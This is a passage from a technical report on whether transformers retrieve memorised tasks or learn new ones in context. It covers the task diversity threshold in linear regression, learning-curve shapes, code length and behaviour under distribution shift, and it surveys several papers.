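weight of task *i* ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (*y*ⱼ − *w*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ)² / 2σ²)

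The predictor uses a weighted average of the stored lists. The weights add up to one, and a task gets more weight the more closely it reproduces the demonstrated outputs. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, but this report calls it the "stored-task predictor". It is the same as Lin and Lee's ideal predictor when the groups have no width, so nothing can shift. No other predictor has a lower expected error on the pretraining tasks, so training rewards the network for imitating it.

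The second predictor is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients as

*w* = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀ*y*

where the rows of X are the demonstrated inputs and *y* is the list of their outputs. It uses no stored tasks. It looks for the coefficients that best fit the demonstrations, with a mild preference for small ones, which comes from the term σ²I. It is the best possible predictor when a task can be any draw from the normal distribution.

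An example with one coefficient shows how they differ. Suppose the stored tasks have slopes of 0.3 and 1.2, the new task has a slope of 0.7, and every demonstration has an input of 1 and an output of 0.7.

| Demonstrations | Slope from stored tasks | Slope from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The stored-task predictor starts close to the right answer only because 0.7 happens to lie near the midpoint of the two stored slopes. With more demonstrations it settles on 0.3, the nearer of the two, and never corrects this error. Ridge regression also depends on its prior, since it starts from zero, the centre of the whole family, but the demonstrations eventually outweigh that prior.

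### More tasks and more training

With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the network relied on retrieval. Its error on those tasks closely followed the stored-task predictor's, and it did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks.

With more than 64 tasks, the network began to depart from the stored-task predictor. Its error on new tasks fell well below that predictor's and approached that of ridge regression, but it no longer reached the lowest possible error on the pretraining tasks. Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks midway between two pretraining tasks. With 32 pretraining tasks, the network did no better on these than the stored-task predictor. With 1,024 it did better but fell short of ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found a similar change on tasks between the pretraining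 ones.

One objection to reading this as a switch to learning is that the network might have memorised all the tasks if it had been trained on each one more. It was trained on 128 million sequences in total, however many tasks there were, so each task came up about 2 million times when there were 64 tasks but only about 3,900 times when there were 32,768.

Raventós and colleagues therefore doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training moved the network away from ridge regression, as the objection predicts. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it moved the network closer to ridge regression on both old and new tasks, even though this kept it from reaching the lowest training error. The direction changes at what they call the task diversity threshold. The network starts to solve new tasks below this threshold, since with 2¹⁰ (1,024) tasks it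 already did so better than a retriever would.

Neither larger batches nor more training steps moved the threshold. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, which didn't move even with eight times the data. Below the threshold, this network typically came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then drifted away. This turning point came later as the number of tasks, *M*, increased, roughly in proportion to *M*⁰·⁴⁷. Beyond about 2¹⁰ tasks that pattern broke, and the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended.

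Raventós and colleagues found that the transformer also beat a predictor that stores every task only roughly, which suggests that the transformer itself does not work this way. The predictor treats each stored list of coefficients as the centre of a small cloud, much like Lin and Lee's groups, so it can cover some of the space between the lists. They gave the clouds whatever width worked best on new tasks.

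The effect of dimension is also evidence against storage. With 8, 16 and 32 variables, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks, so it only doubled each time the number of variables doubled. A predictor that needs a stored task near every possible new one would need exponentially more tasks as the number of variables grew. With 2²⁰ pretraining tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression at every dimension tested, while the stored-task predictor fell further behind as the dimension grew.

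### Which prior the network uses

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian. In Xie and colleagues' account, a model's prior consists of the tasks in its pretraining data. A Bayesian with that prior is the stored-task predictor, which gives no weight to any other task. Above the threshold, the network solves tasks outside its pretraining data by giving up some accuracy on the tasks it trained on. This is good evidence against the theory that in-context learning is inference over the pretraining tasks alone.

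The name is a little misleading because ridge regression is also Bayesian, and its prior is the normal distribution that all the tasks came from. When the researchers drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution instead, networks above the threshold came to match the best predictor for that distribution. So the networks had learned from a finite list of tasks what kind of distribution the tasks came from, and used it as their prior.

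Comparing predictions reveals a network's prior only indirectly, because different priors can produce the same prediction. For example, a prior concentrated at 0.5 for a coefficient and a prior split equally between 0 and 1 both give an average coefficient of 0.5. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover the prior more directly. They let the network continue a sequence with its own predictions, find the task that best fits the completed sequence, and repeat this many times. The distribution of the resulting tasks is the network's implicit posterior, or its prior if the prompt was empty.

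They checked the method on a network trained on coin flips with every possible bias equally likely. After a prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails, the recovered posterior closely matched the exact one. They then applied the method to linear regression and two other task families, and found the task diversity threshold there too. This makes it less likely that the threshold is a side effect of comparing average predictions.

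### A trade-off between fit and complexity

If the stored-task predictor has the lower training error, why would training ever produce anything else? *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* derives an answer by treating pretraining itself as a choice between two hypotheses. One is a memorising predictor, which in regression is the stored-task predictor, and the other is a generalising predictor, which is ridge regression. After *N* training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

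γ × *N*^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is how much memorising reduces the average error on the training data. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, meaning the length of the shortest program that implements each. No one can calculate that length exactly, so the paper estimates it by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

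The first term grows with training and favours memorising. The second is a penalty for complexity that stays fixed during training. The memorising predictor has to store a list of its tasks, so its penalty rises with each task added, while the code for ridge regression stays the same. With few tasks, the list is short and the network memorises almost at once. With more, it generalises early in training and starts to memorise only when the gain in fit exceeds the penalty. With very many, the two predictors give nearly the same answers on the training data, so ΔL is tiny and the switch to memorising may take longer than any practical training run. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a simplified model, where the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few pretraining tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

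The formula also gives the network's output as an average of the two predictors' answers, weighted by these odds. With only three fitted constants for each set of 11 training runs, it accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions. It also worked well for two other task families. However, the measure of complexity is rough. In three of the classification experiments, the formula failed to predict that the networks would memorise until the researchers multiplied the estimated size of the generalising predictor by five.

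On this account, a network that departs from the stored-task predictor can still be approximately Bayesian if its preference for simple solutions counts as part of the prior. The disagreement with Raventós and colleagues is mostly about terminology, since both describe a network that is biased towards its pretraining tasks in some conditions and not in others.

The two papers do disagree about very long training. Raventós and colleagues report that above the threshold a network keeps approaching ridge regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* argues that a network can approach ridge regression and the memorising predictor at the same time. In its regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the distance to both predictors shrank, but the distance to the memorising one shrank faster, which suggests that the network would eventually memorise. However, these task counts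 are well below the thresholds of 2¹¹ or more that Raventós and colleagues measured, and below the threshold they also expect a network to memorise eventually. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a network trained on 32,768 tasks.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers some support for a lasting change. Its networks learned to continue sequences generated by a set of Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. When trained on more than about 256 chains, they could memorise only some of them, and extrapolation suggests that they would memorise none if trained on more than about 5,000.

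The same network can retrieve on some prompts and learn on others. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers that retrieved when a prompt came from a pretraining task and could often learn when it came from a new one. Retrieval and learning used largely separate parts of the network's internal state.

### Scrambled images

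Before the work on regression, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, 2022) had seen a similar change in image classification. They made each task from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by mixing the pixels with a random formula and shuffling which label went with which digit. The network saw up to 100 images from one task in sequence and had to label each image using the labelled ones before it.

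The trained networks behaved in three different ways depending on the number of pretraining tasks. With few tasks, a network labelled images correctly from the start and gained nothing from the demonstrations, because it could recognise the task from a single image. With more tasks, it improved as it saw more demonstrations, but only on tasks from pretraining. With at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks, it also improved on new tasks.

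The middle phase is a very clear example of task retrieval. Accuracy rises with the number of demonstrations, as it would if the network were learning, and only a test on new tasks shows that the network is not learning.

Kirsch and colleagues also trained ordinary networks that saw one image at a time and so had no demonstrations to learn from. The number of tasks these networks could handle grew in proportion to their size. Above a certain size, a transformer that saw the whole sequence could handle a seemingly unlimited number. This fits the idea that models trained on enough tasks learn in context because memorizing the tasks would take more capacity than storing a procedure for learning them.

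The change was abrupt in individual networks. Near the boundary, at around 6,000 tasks, networks that differed only in their random starting point ended up either memorising or generalising, with almost none in between. This is hard to explain as a smooth blend of two predictors, although such a blend can also shift quickly near the point where the odds between them are even.

These transformers could classify images quite different from their training data. A transformer trained only on scrambled digits was given 99 labelled pictures of clothing and identified the hundredth correctly 62% of the time. A conventional classifier that updated its weights after each example reached 51%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the transformer's accuracy was only 19%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

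It is less clear that the networks built a rule for each task. They also scored 100% on a set of ten random points with random labels, where the only way to succeed is to find the same point earlier in the sequence and repeat its label. A network could classify many pictures of clothing in a similar way, by copying the label of the most similar picture. If a network's performance doesn't depend on the tasks seen in pretraining, it isn't retrieving the answers from its weights, but it could still be copying them from context. The regression experiments are stronger evidence against copying, because a network that repeated the output of a similar input would not match ridge regression.

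### Generalising as unfinished memorising

Some researchers have explained the change as a competition between two circuits in the transformer, one for memorising and one for generalising. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (November 2026) showed that kernel regression, a much simpler method, behaves the same way. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input from the outputs of similar training inputs. It uses a fixed measure of similarity, so unlike a transformer, it can't develop internal features or circuits suited to the problem. In their experiments, each training input is a whole prompt.

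Kernel regression fits simple patterns first and needs more data for complicated ones. Turnbull and Simon worked out the order in which it picks up the parts of the stored-task predictor. The first part is the average of the pretraining tasks, which the method applies to every prompt. The next important part, written here for a prompt with *L* demonstrations and tasks that average to zero, is proportional to

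(*y*₁*x*₁ + *y*₂*x*₂ + … + *y*_L *x*_L) · *x*_new

The case with one variable and no noise shows most easily why this helps. Each output *y* is then *w* times *x*, so *yx* is *w* times *x*², and the sum is *w* times a positive number that doesn't depend on the task. With many demonstrations, the expression therefore recovers the coefficients of any linear function, whether or not it was in pretraining. The later parts depend on finer details of the list of pretraining tasks and pull the prediction towards the nearest of those tasks.

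The error on new tasks therefore falls and then rises as training data accumulates. In this setting, a generalising solution is a memorising solution that the method has only partly fitted. With *L* demonstrations and *d* variables, the second part alone recovers only about *L*/(*L* + *d* + 1) of the coefficients' size, or 64% for the 16 demonstrations and 8 variables in the original experiment. The method therefore only approximates ridge regression unless prompts are long.

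The theory also changes what the threshold measures. It says that memorising relies on the ways the list of tasks differs from a perfect normal distribution, and a longer random list differs less. If so, how the tasks are distributed matters more than how many there are. Turnbull and Simon tested this with three variables and just four tasks, chosen to average zero and spread equally in all directions. A simple network with fixed features generalised almost perfectly to new tasks and hadn't begun to memorise after a billion training samples.

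They then trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks, with the same number of variables, demonstrations and noise level as Raventós and colleagues. The sets of tasks had the same average and spread and differed mainly in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. Networks trained on ordinary random tasks approached ridge regression and then memorised. Those whose tasks had a smaller excess of kurtosis did so later, and those whose tasks had no excess kept generalising to the end of training. These last networks saw only 256 tasks, whereas the original network had still been moving towards memorising with 16,384.

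This is strong evidence that the number of tasks doesn't matter in itself, at least for linear regression with normally distributed inputs, the only case the theory covers. It is weaker evidence that features don't matter. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compared a kernel method with one that learns features, on functions that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs. With more pretraining tasks, both methods did better on new tasks, but the kernel method became less accurate on its old ones. For the feature-learning method, the main effect was the improvement on new tasks.

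The network gets the new coefficients from the prompt, so this is task learning, whatever the network would have become with more training. If it generalises only because it hasn't finished memorising the pretraining tasks, that explains how it came to have the procedure, but the coefficients still come from the prompt.

### Limits of the test

Even above the threshold, the network has learned only how to learn linear functions. The new tasks have the same form and come from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks, so only their specific values are new. The network no longer depends on the particular tasks seen in pretraining, but it still depends on the family they came from. Tasks outside the range covered in pretraining require a separate test.

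The test also becomes weaker as the pretraining tasks become denser. If every possible new task is close to a stored one, the two reference predictors agree, and the test can't distinguish a perfect retriever from a learner. In the regression experiments, the predictors still differed greatly at the threshold, so this problem doesn't affect that result. For a family with fewer possible tasks, such as assigning two symbols to two classes, pretraining could easily include every task.

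Applying any of this to a language model is a larger problem, because the stored-task predictor needs a complete list of the pretraining tasks, and nobody can write one for a model trained on web text. It isn't even clear what counts as one task. Translation from French could be a single task or a separate one for every subject and style, and each choice would give a different predictor. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) points out that even measuring how often a single natural task occurs in the training data is difficult, because examples of it take so many forms.

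Raventós and colleagues suggest that if a moderate number of tasks is enough for regression, language models may be able to solve many tasks quite unlike their training text. That is possible, but the thresholds can't be applied directly to language models because the experiments used equally common tasks, while tasks in ordinary text probably range from ubiquitous to almost unique. Size also seems to have a different effect. In these experiments, larger networks often memorised more, and the threshold rose as the small network grew, whereas larger language models were generally better at adopting new labels. Ordinary text may contain too many tasks for even the largest models to store, but no one has measured this.

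An experimenter could get around part of the problem by adding tasks to the training data. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, researchers studied which tasks models of different sizes pick up by mixing examples of an artificial task, one unlikely to occur in ordinary text, into the pretraining data of OLMo language models at a controlled frequency. Someone could add a known set of related mappings in the same way, then test the trained model on a mapping left out of the set to see whether its answers leaned towards the added mappings.

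Only rougher versions of the test are available for existing models. They use a task the model certainly knows, such as ordinary addition in the case of the altered sums given to GPT-4. They can show how strongly that one task influences the answers, but not whether the answers are independent of everything else in pretraining.

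## The shape of the learning curve

An experimenter can measure a model's error on a task after one demonstration, two, four and so on, and plot the results as a learning curve. This doesn't require a list of the model's pretraining tasks. Retrieval and learning should produce different curves, because choosing among stored tasks takes a different amount of evidence than estimating unknown quantities.

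### Choosing a task and estimating one

Suppose a model stores M equally likely tasks, and each demonstration halves the odds of every wrong task against the right one. After *k* demonstrations, the combined odds of the wrong tasks are

(M − 1) / 2ᵏ

These odds fall to about one when *k* = log₂ M, and every further demonstration halves them. This takes ten demonstrations with 1,024 stored tasks and about twenty with a million. Stronger or weaker evidence changes the base of the logarithm but not the pattern. The model's squared error is at most the weight on the wrong tasks times the largest squared gap between the stored tasks' answers, so the error also eventually falls exponentially.

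Suppose the model has to estimate *d* unknown coefficients from *k* demonstrations whose outputs have noise of variance σ². The least-squares estimate differs from the true coefficients by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, where the rows of X are the inputs and ε is the list of noise values. If the inputs are independent with variance one, XᵀX is close to *k* times the identity matrix when *k* is large, so each coefficient has an error variance of about σ²/*k*. The prediction for a new input combines *d* of these errors, which gives an expected squared error of about σ²*d*/*k*. For normally distributed inputs, the exact figure is σ²*d*/(*k* − *d* − 1) once *k* exceeds *d* + 1. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations when *k* is much larger than *d*.

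The table compares the two, with eight coefficients and a noise variance of 0.25. The middle columns show a probability and the last column shows a squared error, so we can compare only how they fall.

| Demonstrations | Weight on wrong tasks, 1,024 stored | Weight on wrong tasks, about a million stored | Least-squares error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
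| 40 | one in a billion | one in a million | 0.065 |
| 80 | negligible | negligible | 0.028 |

### The case without noise

The contrast is greatest when the outputs are exact. Suppose a model stores three tasks with two coefficients each, (1, 2), (2, −1) and (−1, 3), and the prompt shows that the input (1, 1) gives 1. The stored tasks would give 3, 1 and 2, so the task must be (2, −1), and the model can answer every later question correctly. An unlucky input such as (3, 1) would leave two tasks tied at 5, but an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of causing a tie. One example therefore almost surely identifies the task, however long the list is. (This assumes unlimited precision. An output recorded in 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values and can't single out one task from a million.)

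A learner without the list knows only that the two coefficients add up to 1. Least squares picks the smallest pair that fits, (0.5, 0.5), and predicts 1.5 for the input (2, 1), where the right answer is 3. A second demonstration, that (1, 0) gives 2, determines both coefficients. In general, least squares needs *d* demonstrations to determine *d* coefficients. The first *k* demonstrations fix the function in *k* of its *d* directions, so if no direction is special, the expected error falls to 1 − *k*/*d* of its starting value. With 20 coefficients, the error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 20 demonstrations, while the retriever's error drops to 0 after one.

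### Transformers that follow least squares

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on this noise-free problem with 20 coefficients. Each of the 32 million training prompts used a new random function. On unseen functions, the network's error stayed close to that of least squares for every number of demonstrations they tried. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

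The error at which the curve levels off is as informative as its slope. A retriever limited to the 32 million training functions would improve faster at first but then stop improving. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best of those functions would leave an error of about 0.2, because 32 million points are very sparse in 20 dimensions. They also trained a network on only 10,000 functions. The best of these would leave an error of about 0.5, but the network still came close to the original network's accuracy.

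Many functions fit a prompt of ten demonstrations perfectly. The researchers kept such a prompt fixed and varied the new input. The network's predictions closely matched the part of the function that the ten inputs had revealed, as least-squares predictions would.

With noise added to the outputs at test time, the network's error rose again near 20 demonstrations before it resumed falling. Statisticians call this double descent. It happens to least squares because the denominator in the formula for the exact error approaches zero as *k* falls towards *d* + 1, which greatly magnifies the effect of the noise. Ridge regression with the right allowance for noise would avoid this rise, but the network had trained only on exact outputs. The network shared a weakness of least squares as well as its accuracy, which is better evidence of a similar procedure than low error alone.

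Another network had to learn functions in which only three of the 20 coefficients were nonzero, without being given which three. After ten demonstrations its error was 0.09, close to the 0.08 of Lasso, a standard method for such problems. Least squares would leave an error of roughly 0.5. In principle four exact demonstrations are enough, because a wrong set of three coefficients can fit any three outputs but almost never a fourth. Part of the task is choosing among the 1,140 possible sets of three, and the rest is estimating the coefficients' values, so the learning curve combines both processes.

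Another network was trained on functions computed by small neural networks, then tested on linear functions. Its error was 0.34 after 20 demonstrations and 0.01 after 100, while the network trained on linear functions had reached 0.02 after 20. Both networks were tested on the same family of functions and got the coefficients from the prompt. Their curves differed because one had been pretrained on a much wider range of functions.

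### What a matching curve establishes

Two predictors can have the same average error but disagree on individual prompts. Akyürek and colleagues therefore measured the average squared difference between their network's predictions and those of a standard method on the same prompts. They also fitted a linear function to the network's answers to many new inputs to recover the coefficients it was in effect using. By both measures, the network matched ordinary least squares when the outputs had no noise. When the training data had noise or the network had fewer layers, other methods, including ridge regression and gradient descent, fitted better. Large networks approached the ideal Bayesian predictor.

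A match of this kind rules out retrieval from a short list of coefficients. It doesn't reveal the procedure, because gradient descent run to convergence and a direct solution of the equations can give identical answers. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer could carry out either. A fixed number of layers is enough for one gradient step or for adding one demonstration to a ridge regression, although the second needs a width that grows as *d*² instead of *d*. Finding out which procedure, if either, a trained transformer uses requires looking inside it.

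### Curves from large models

For a large pretrained model, nobody knows the right curve to compare with, and most published curves have few points. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports the accuracy of models that take both images and text on examples where the correct answer conflicts with the answer that training makes likely. Accuracy rose for every model family when the number of demonstrations increased from zero to 16, with gains from 9.7% for Qwen3-VL to 30.3% for Qwen3.5. Within the Qwen3-VL family, which runs from 2 to 235 billion parameters, larger models gained more.

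The paper argues that if demonstrations taught only the format, accuracy should rise just as much on examples that have the same format but don't conflict with the model's expectations. This is a sensible control, but accuracy on those examples was already high without demonstrations, which left it less room to rise. The pattern resembles the earlier result that larger language models gain more from demonstrations with arbitrary labels. A rise over 16 demonstrations also fits either predicted curve. Telling 1/*k* from an exponential requires precise error measurements over a wide range of *k*.

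Flat curves are no easier to interpret. *VideoNet* (2026) tested whether models could recognise specialised actions in video clips after seeing up to three example clips. Most models gained little from the examples, while people gained far more. The paper leaves open whether one clip gave the models enough information or they couldn't use the others. With three examples and easier wrong options, GPT-5.4 reached 81.0% and people 93.5%, so the model failed to use at least some of the information in the task.

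*V-ICAL Bench* (2026) tests how models act in interactive environments after watching a demonstration video. The videos clearly helped when the written instructions were basic, but made little difference when the instructions spelled out the rules. A flat curve here meant that the demonstrations repeated what the model had already read. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, the video could even worsen performance. The models could balance the pole using physics they already knew, but they misjudged its angle in the video.

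A curve can also level off because the model uses its evidence imperfectly. *Diffusion Transformers are Provably Optimal In-context Generators* (2026), a theoretical paper on generating new outputs from examples, separates the uncertainty that remains after a finite prompt from the error in what the model learned during training. More demonstrations reduce only the uncertainty. A plateau could therefore mean that the right task isn't among the stored ones, or that the model has learned a slightly inaccurate way of estimating it.

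### Code length

Accuracy can hide changes in a model's probabilities, as it did in the early experiments with random labels. Code length uses the probabilities instead. A label that the model gave probability *p* adds −log₂ *p* bits to the code length, which is 0.86 bits at a probability of 55% and 0.01 at 99%.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the inputs and identical copies of a learner, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them one at a time, in a code based on the learner's current prediction, and after each label they both update their copies. The total cost is

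L = −log₂ *p*(*y*₁ | *x*₁) − log₂ *p*(*y*₂ | *x*₂, first pair) − …

which is the area under the learning curve. A fast learner costs fewer bits than a slow one, even if they end up equally accurate.

Researchers had disagreed about whether breaking the questions in HotpotQA, a reading test, into simpler ones helps. Perez and colleagues found that answers to the simpler questions shortened the code and helped most at moderate levels of error. Models trained on the full dataset needed them less. Some earlier studies saw little benefit partly because they had looked only at final performance.

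The learners in that work changed their weights after each block of labels, but the sum also applies to a frozen model that reads a growing prompt, and it gives a total for each of the two predicted curves. A perfect retriever gives the right task a prior of 1/M, so it gives the whole list of labels at least 1/M of the probability that the right task would. Its code is therefore at most log₂ M bits longer than the code of someone who knew the task from the start, however many labels there are. For a learner with *d* unknown coefficients, the excess keeps growing. An average squared error of σ²*d*/*k* adds about *d*/(2*k*) nats (1.44 bits each) to the code for the next label, and the total grows to roughly (*d*/2) log₂ *k* bits. With eight coefficients, each doubling of the prompt adds four bits. After 1,024 demonstrations, the learner's code is about 40 bits longer than if it had known the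 task, while the excess for a retriever with a million stored tasks is at most 20 bits.

### Eliciting and teaching

Fine-tuning raises the same question as prompting, since a few training examples may teach a model something or only bring out an ability it had. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell these apart by how much of the code length the model turns into better predictions. With *n* training examples,

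excess description length = L − *n* × (average cost per new label after training)

The excess is the area between the learning curve and its final level. If the labels are random and the model's predictions already reflect that, the curve never falls and the excess is zero.

Their theory predicts that when training elicits a latent ability, the total is small relative to the improvement, and the excess per example shrinks from the start as *n* grows. When training teaches a new ability, the total is large, and the excess per example may rise before it shrinks. One reason for the rise is that a task may have several parts. If it has 20 equally common parts, a learner needs about 72 random examples on average to see them all, and until then it cannot answer some test questions.

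The two noise-free curves from above show both signatures. The table uses squared error in place of bits, with 20 coefficients for the learner.

| Examples | Retriever, total | Retriever, per example | Learner, total | Learner, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 2.75 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 10.5 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.03 | 10.5 | 0.26 |

Both end with no error, but the learner's total is over ten times as large. The learner's excess per example rises until the last coefficient is determined.

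A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit of information on average, so choosing among a million equally likely tasks with such labels takes at least 20 examples on average. A single example can be enough if its label is a long written answer or an exact number. Donoway and colleagues argue that even a yes-or-no label can supply log₂ *m* bits by eliminating all but one of *m* hypotheses. That can happen, but not on average. If only one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses predicts "yes", a "yes" supplies ten bits but has a probability of 1/1,024, and the far more common "no" supplies almost none. Donoway and colleagues also write that the mutual information between label and hypothesis can reach log₂ *m* when the label has little entropy. This is a mistake, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either one.

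Donoway and colleagues preview experiments from a companion paper, and the results support the two signatures in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, they taught a model a skill such as multiplication before training it on a task that needed the skill. Training on the task then followed the eliciting pattern instead of the teaching one, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This design is particularly good because the experimenters controlled whether the model already had the ability.

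All of this concerns fine-tuning, and the paper's experiments don't test the signatures on prompts. The definition carries over to prompts if we replace the loss after training with the loss when all *n* demonstrations are in the prompt, but some of the theory doesn't carry over. The proof that the excess is never negative on average assumes that more examples don't make predictions worse, but in-context error sometimes rises before it falls. The paper also reports how many bits each trainable parameter can hold before performance suffers, which has no equivalent when the weights don't change.

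One of its warnings does apply to prompts. A model may have to learn a format, such as beginning with "The answer is", as well as the task. It usually learns the format quickly, which causes an early drop in loss that looks like elicitation. The paper recommends scoring only the words that give the answer.

### The value of context in bits

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, published in October, split the value of a prompt into parts that separate format from content. They measure how many bits the context saves on a new question, compared with no context, and prove that on average

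bits saved = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations about answers. A context can provide this benefit even if it contains no information about the particular answer. Decoding loss is how much worse the model's prediction is than the best one possible from what it has stored. The same equation holds whether the model reads the examples in its prompt or is fine-tuned on them.

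The film reviews marked "@" and "#" can illustrate this with invented probabilities. Suppose that a coin toss decides for each prompt which symbol means good, and that without demonstrations the model gives each symbol a probability of 1%. Its loss on the right symbol is 6.64 bits. Demonstrations with randomly assigned symbols could raise both probabilities to 50%, which cuts the loss to one bit. This reduction of 5.64 bits is all prior repair. Consistent demonstrations provide the last bit of information, but if the model gives the right symbol a probability of 90%, a loss of 0.15 bits remains from decoding. Most of the drop in the curve would come from learning which symbols to use rather than what they mean. Chlon and Huang attribute the benefit of demonstrations with random labels to prior repair.

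However, the information term doesn't separate retrieval from learning. A prompt showing that the user wants French and not Spanish gives the model information about the answer, even though the model already knew both translations.

The measured curves depend heavily on which examples come first. One network predicts which points in space an object fills, given points on its surface. Its loss on a small feature of the object was 4.99 bits per point at the start. Adding one patch of surface that included the feature cut the loss to 0.05, while adding eight patches that missed it raised the loss to 9.06. Adding to a context can't reduce the information in it, so the increase must come from what the network failed to store or use. An experimenter who tries only one order of demonstrations might therefore see a sudden drop, a gradual drop or a rise from the same model on the same task.

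Language models can leave information unused too. Chlon and Huang fine-tuned GPT-2, an early, small language model, on text that also fitted in its prompt, and found that the prompted version had a decoding loss of at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. They also found that GPT-2's log loss on successive parts of its prompt matched a learning curve measured on separate questions to within about two standard errors. If this holds for larger models, researchers can estimate the whole curve from the probabilities a model assigns in a single long prompt, provided that the examples come in random order.

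### Fast learners and slow retrievers

The predicted curves describe how much a model has to find out, which is only loosely related to whether its weights already contained the answer. Learning what "@" means in a particular prompt takes one bit of information, so a single clear example can make the curve drop sharply, as it would for retrieval from a list of two. A learner whose prior is narrow and correct starts with a low error and improves very little, and its curve alone doesn't show that it would have adapted to a different task.

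It is just as easy to mistake retrieval for learning. If a retriever stores a million tasks and each demonstration halves the odds of each wrong one, it makes almost no visible progress for the first 15 or so demonstrations. Its excess description length per example then rises before it shrinks, which is supposed to be the mark of teaching.

Retrieval can even reproduce the 1/*k* curve. Suppose a model stores only 1,000 slopes, evenly spaced between −1 and 1, and every demonstration has an input of 1 and noise with a variance of 0.25. Neighbouring slopes differ by only 0.002, so each demonstration provides almost no evidence about which of two neighbours is right, and the simple rule that log₂ 1,000, or about ten, demonstrations are enough no longer applies. The retriever narrows down the slope at the same rate as a learner that considers every value in the range, with a typical error of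 0.5/√*k*. The spacing starts to matter only when this error falls to about 0.001, which takes 250,000 demonstrations. Code length doesn't distinguish the two any sooner, because by then not knowing the slope has added about nine bits to the learner's code length, still below the retriever's ceiling of ten.

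## Behaviour on inputs and tasks unlike those seen before

The retriever that stores 1,000 slopes between −1 and 1 matches a learner's curve only if the right slope is in that range. If the demonstrations have a slope of 3, the retriever chooses 1, its nearest stored slope, and more demonstrations don't bring it any closer. A learner without that limit reaches 3. This is why researchers test models on inputs and tasks unlike those in training, where a learned rule should still work but a stored answer should not.

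An experimenter can change the inputs throughout the prompt (a covariate shift), make the final input unlike the demonstrated ones (a query shift), or use a function unlike those in pretraining (a task shift). Only a task shift directly tests for retrieval. A model that has retrieved "double and add three" can apply it to 5,000 as well as to 5, so handling new inputs doesn't show that it learned the function from the prompt. A query shift is more useful for detecting copying from the prompt, because a model that copies needs a demonstration similar to the new input.

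### Changed inputs

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) analyses all three shifts in a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention. Given a long enough prompt, this network copes with new tasks and new queries but not with a change in the inputs as a whole. The reason is easiest to see with one variable. If the inputs average zero, the network's prediction for a new input *x* is approximately

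*x* × (average of *yx* over the demonstrations) / *v*

where *v* is the variance of the training inputs, which the weights now store. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and *v* is 1. If the inputs in the prompt also have a variance of 1, the average of *yx* is 0.5 and the prediction is right. If their variance is 4, the average is 2, and the network predicts as if the slope were 2. Least squares divides by the spread of the inputs in the prompt instead, so it gets 0.5 both times.

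The network estimates the slope from the prompt in both cases. The estimate goes wrong because the weights store a fact about typical inputs, not because the network retrieved the wrong task.

Full-sized transformers have the same weakness. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained transformers on linear functions of ten variables, each averaging zero, then tested them with every average shifted to 2 or 4. With an average of 2, the transformers got worse, though less erratically than a simpler network built for the same problem. With an average of 4, neither kind of network showed any in-context learning. Without noise, least squares would still find the exact function from ten of these examples, so the transformers' procedure matches least squares only on inputs like those in training.

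Failure on new inputs can come from a lack of variety in training. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gave each training sequence its own randomly chosen spread of inputs, and the resulting transformer handled shifted inputs better.

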